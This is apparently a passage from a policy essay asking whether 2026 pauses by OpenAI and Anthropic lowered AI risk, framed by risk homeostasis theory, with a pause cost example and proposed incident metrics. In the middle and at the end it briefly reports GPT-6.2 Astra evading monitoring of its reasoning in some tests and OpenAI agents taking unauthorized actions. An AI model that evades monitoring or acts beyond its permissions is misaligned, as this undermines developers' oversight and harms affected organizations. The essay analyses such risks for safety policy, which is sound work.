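|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April) | Later Claude models reached customers with cyber safeguards |
| Internal access to OpenAI's long-running model | Limited access restored before July 20 |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models (September 20) | Resumed on October 1 |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
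| Initial training of Anthropic's next model (November) | Planned for January |

Most of these restraints applied to training, internal use or unreleased models. Customers could keep using the models they already had, so the pauses probably did little to slow everyday use.

After Sweden switched to driving on the right, its accident rates fell but later returned to their old level. A similar return at the AI companies would fit risk homeostasis, and much of the activity did resume within weeks. But some of the new precautions have lasted. In November, OpenAI was still training its frontier models without live internet access. It was also monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed.

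If those precautions make each action safer and use only returns to its old level, total risk will be lower than before, contrary to risk homeostasis theory. But if OpenAI uses them to justify more use or more dangerous capabilities, the added risk could cancel some or all of that reduction.

GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to expect the second outcome. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about unauthorized behavior and released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later. The system card, as Zvi quotes it, calls GPT-6.2 the first OpenAI release to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on alignment but in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These results do not show that total risk rose, because OpenAI also applied what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. And since the comparison is with GPT-6, it is unclear whether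 GPT-6.2 fixed the problem with GPT-6.1.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no bad news prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security. In Wilde's terms, Anthropic lowered the level of risk it was willing to accept, and his theory predicts that such a change can have a lasting effect. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei says he will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A waiting period limits early exposure even when tests find nothing wrong, which is useful because the most worrying behavior of Mythos Preview appeared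 only after its 24-hour review.

### The cost of holding back

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

Suppose a pause would prevent $100 million of expected harm, including $20 million to the developer itself. The pause would cost the developer $50 million, including $35 million of business lost to rivals. The developer will not pause, even though the harm prevented is twice the cost. If its rivals had to pause too, it would keep that business and its cost would fall to $15 million, less than the $20 million of harm it would avoid. This is the main argument for shared rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*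 suggests that it may be good to start with regulation in one country instead of waiting for an international agreement. Developers elsewhere could still gain on those who slow down, which is one reason Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring.

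The delay is also small compared with the speedup in development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months, or about seven and a half months with the six-week delay.

### Records that would show the total

Air traffic agencies record how much aircraft fly, how often they pass one another and how often they leave their assigned height. AI developers could publish similar figures for each quarter:

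- the number of actions their agents took, by type of task and tool;
- the permissions that users and staff granted, such as internet access, passwords or automatic approval;
- the share of actions that a person or a program checked before they took effect, and the share checked only afterward;
- the number of serious incidents, under a fixed definition, with the harm each one caused.

The figures are much more useful together than separately. Take a developer that finds 100 serious incidents in one quarter and 120 in the next, while its agents' actions triple:

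| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 billion | 30 billion | × 3 |
| Incidents found | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Incidents found per billion actions | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Share of actions checked | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Estimated incidents in total | 200 | 150 | −25% |

The count rose here only because the developer checked more of the actions, so it is not evidence that total harm is rising. The estimates in the last row assume that checks find every incident and that incidents are as common among unchecked actions as among checked ones. If the developer checks the riskiest actions first, the estimates will be too high, especially in the first quarter. The developer could test for this by checking a random sample of the unchecked actions.

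OpenAI has disclosed parts of such a record. It monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. To tell whether that activity is becoming more common, outsiders would also need to know when it happened, how many actions the agents took and how many of those OpenAI has examined.
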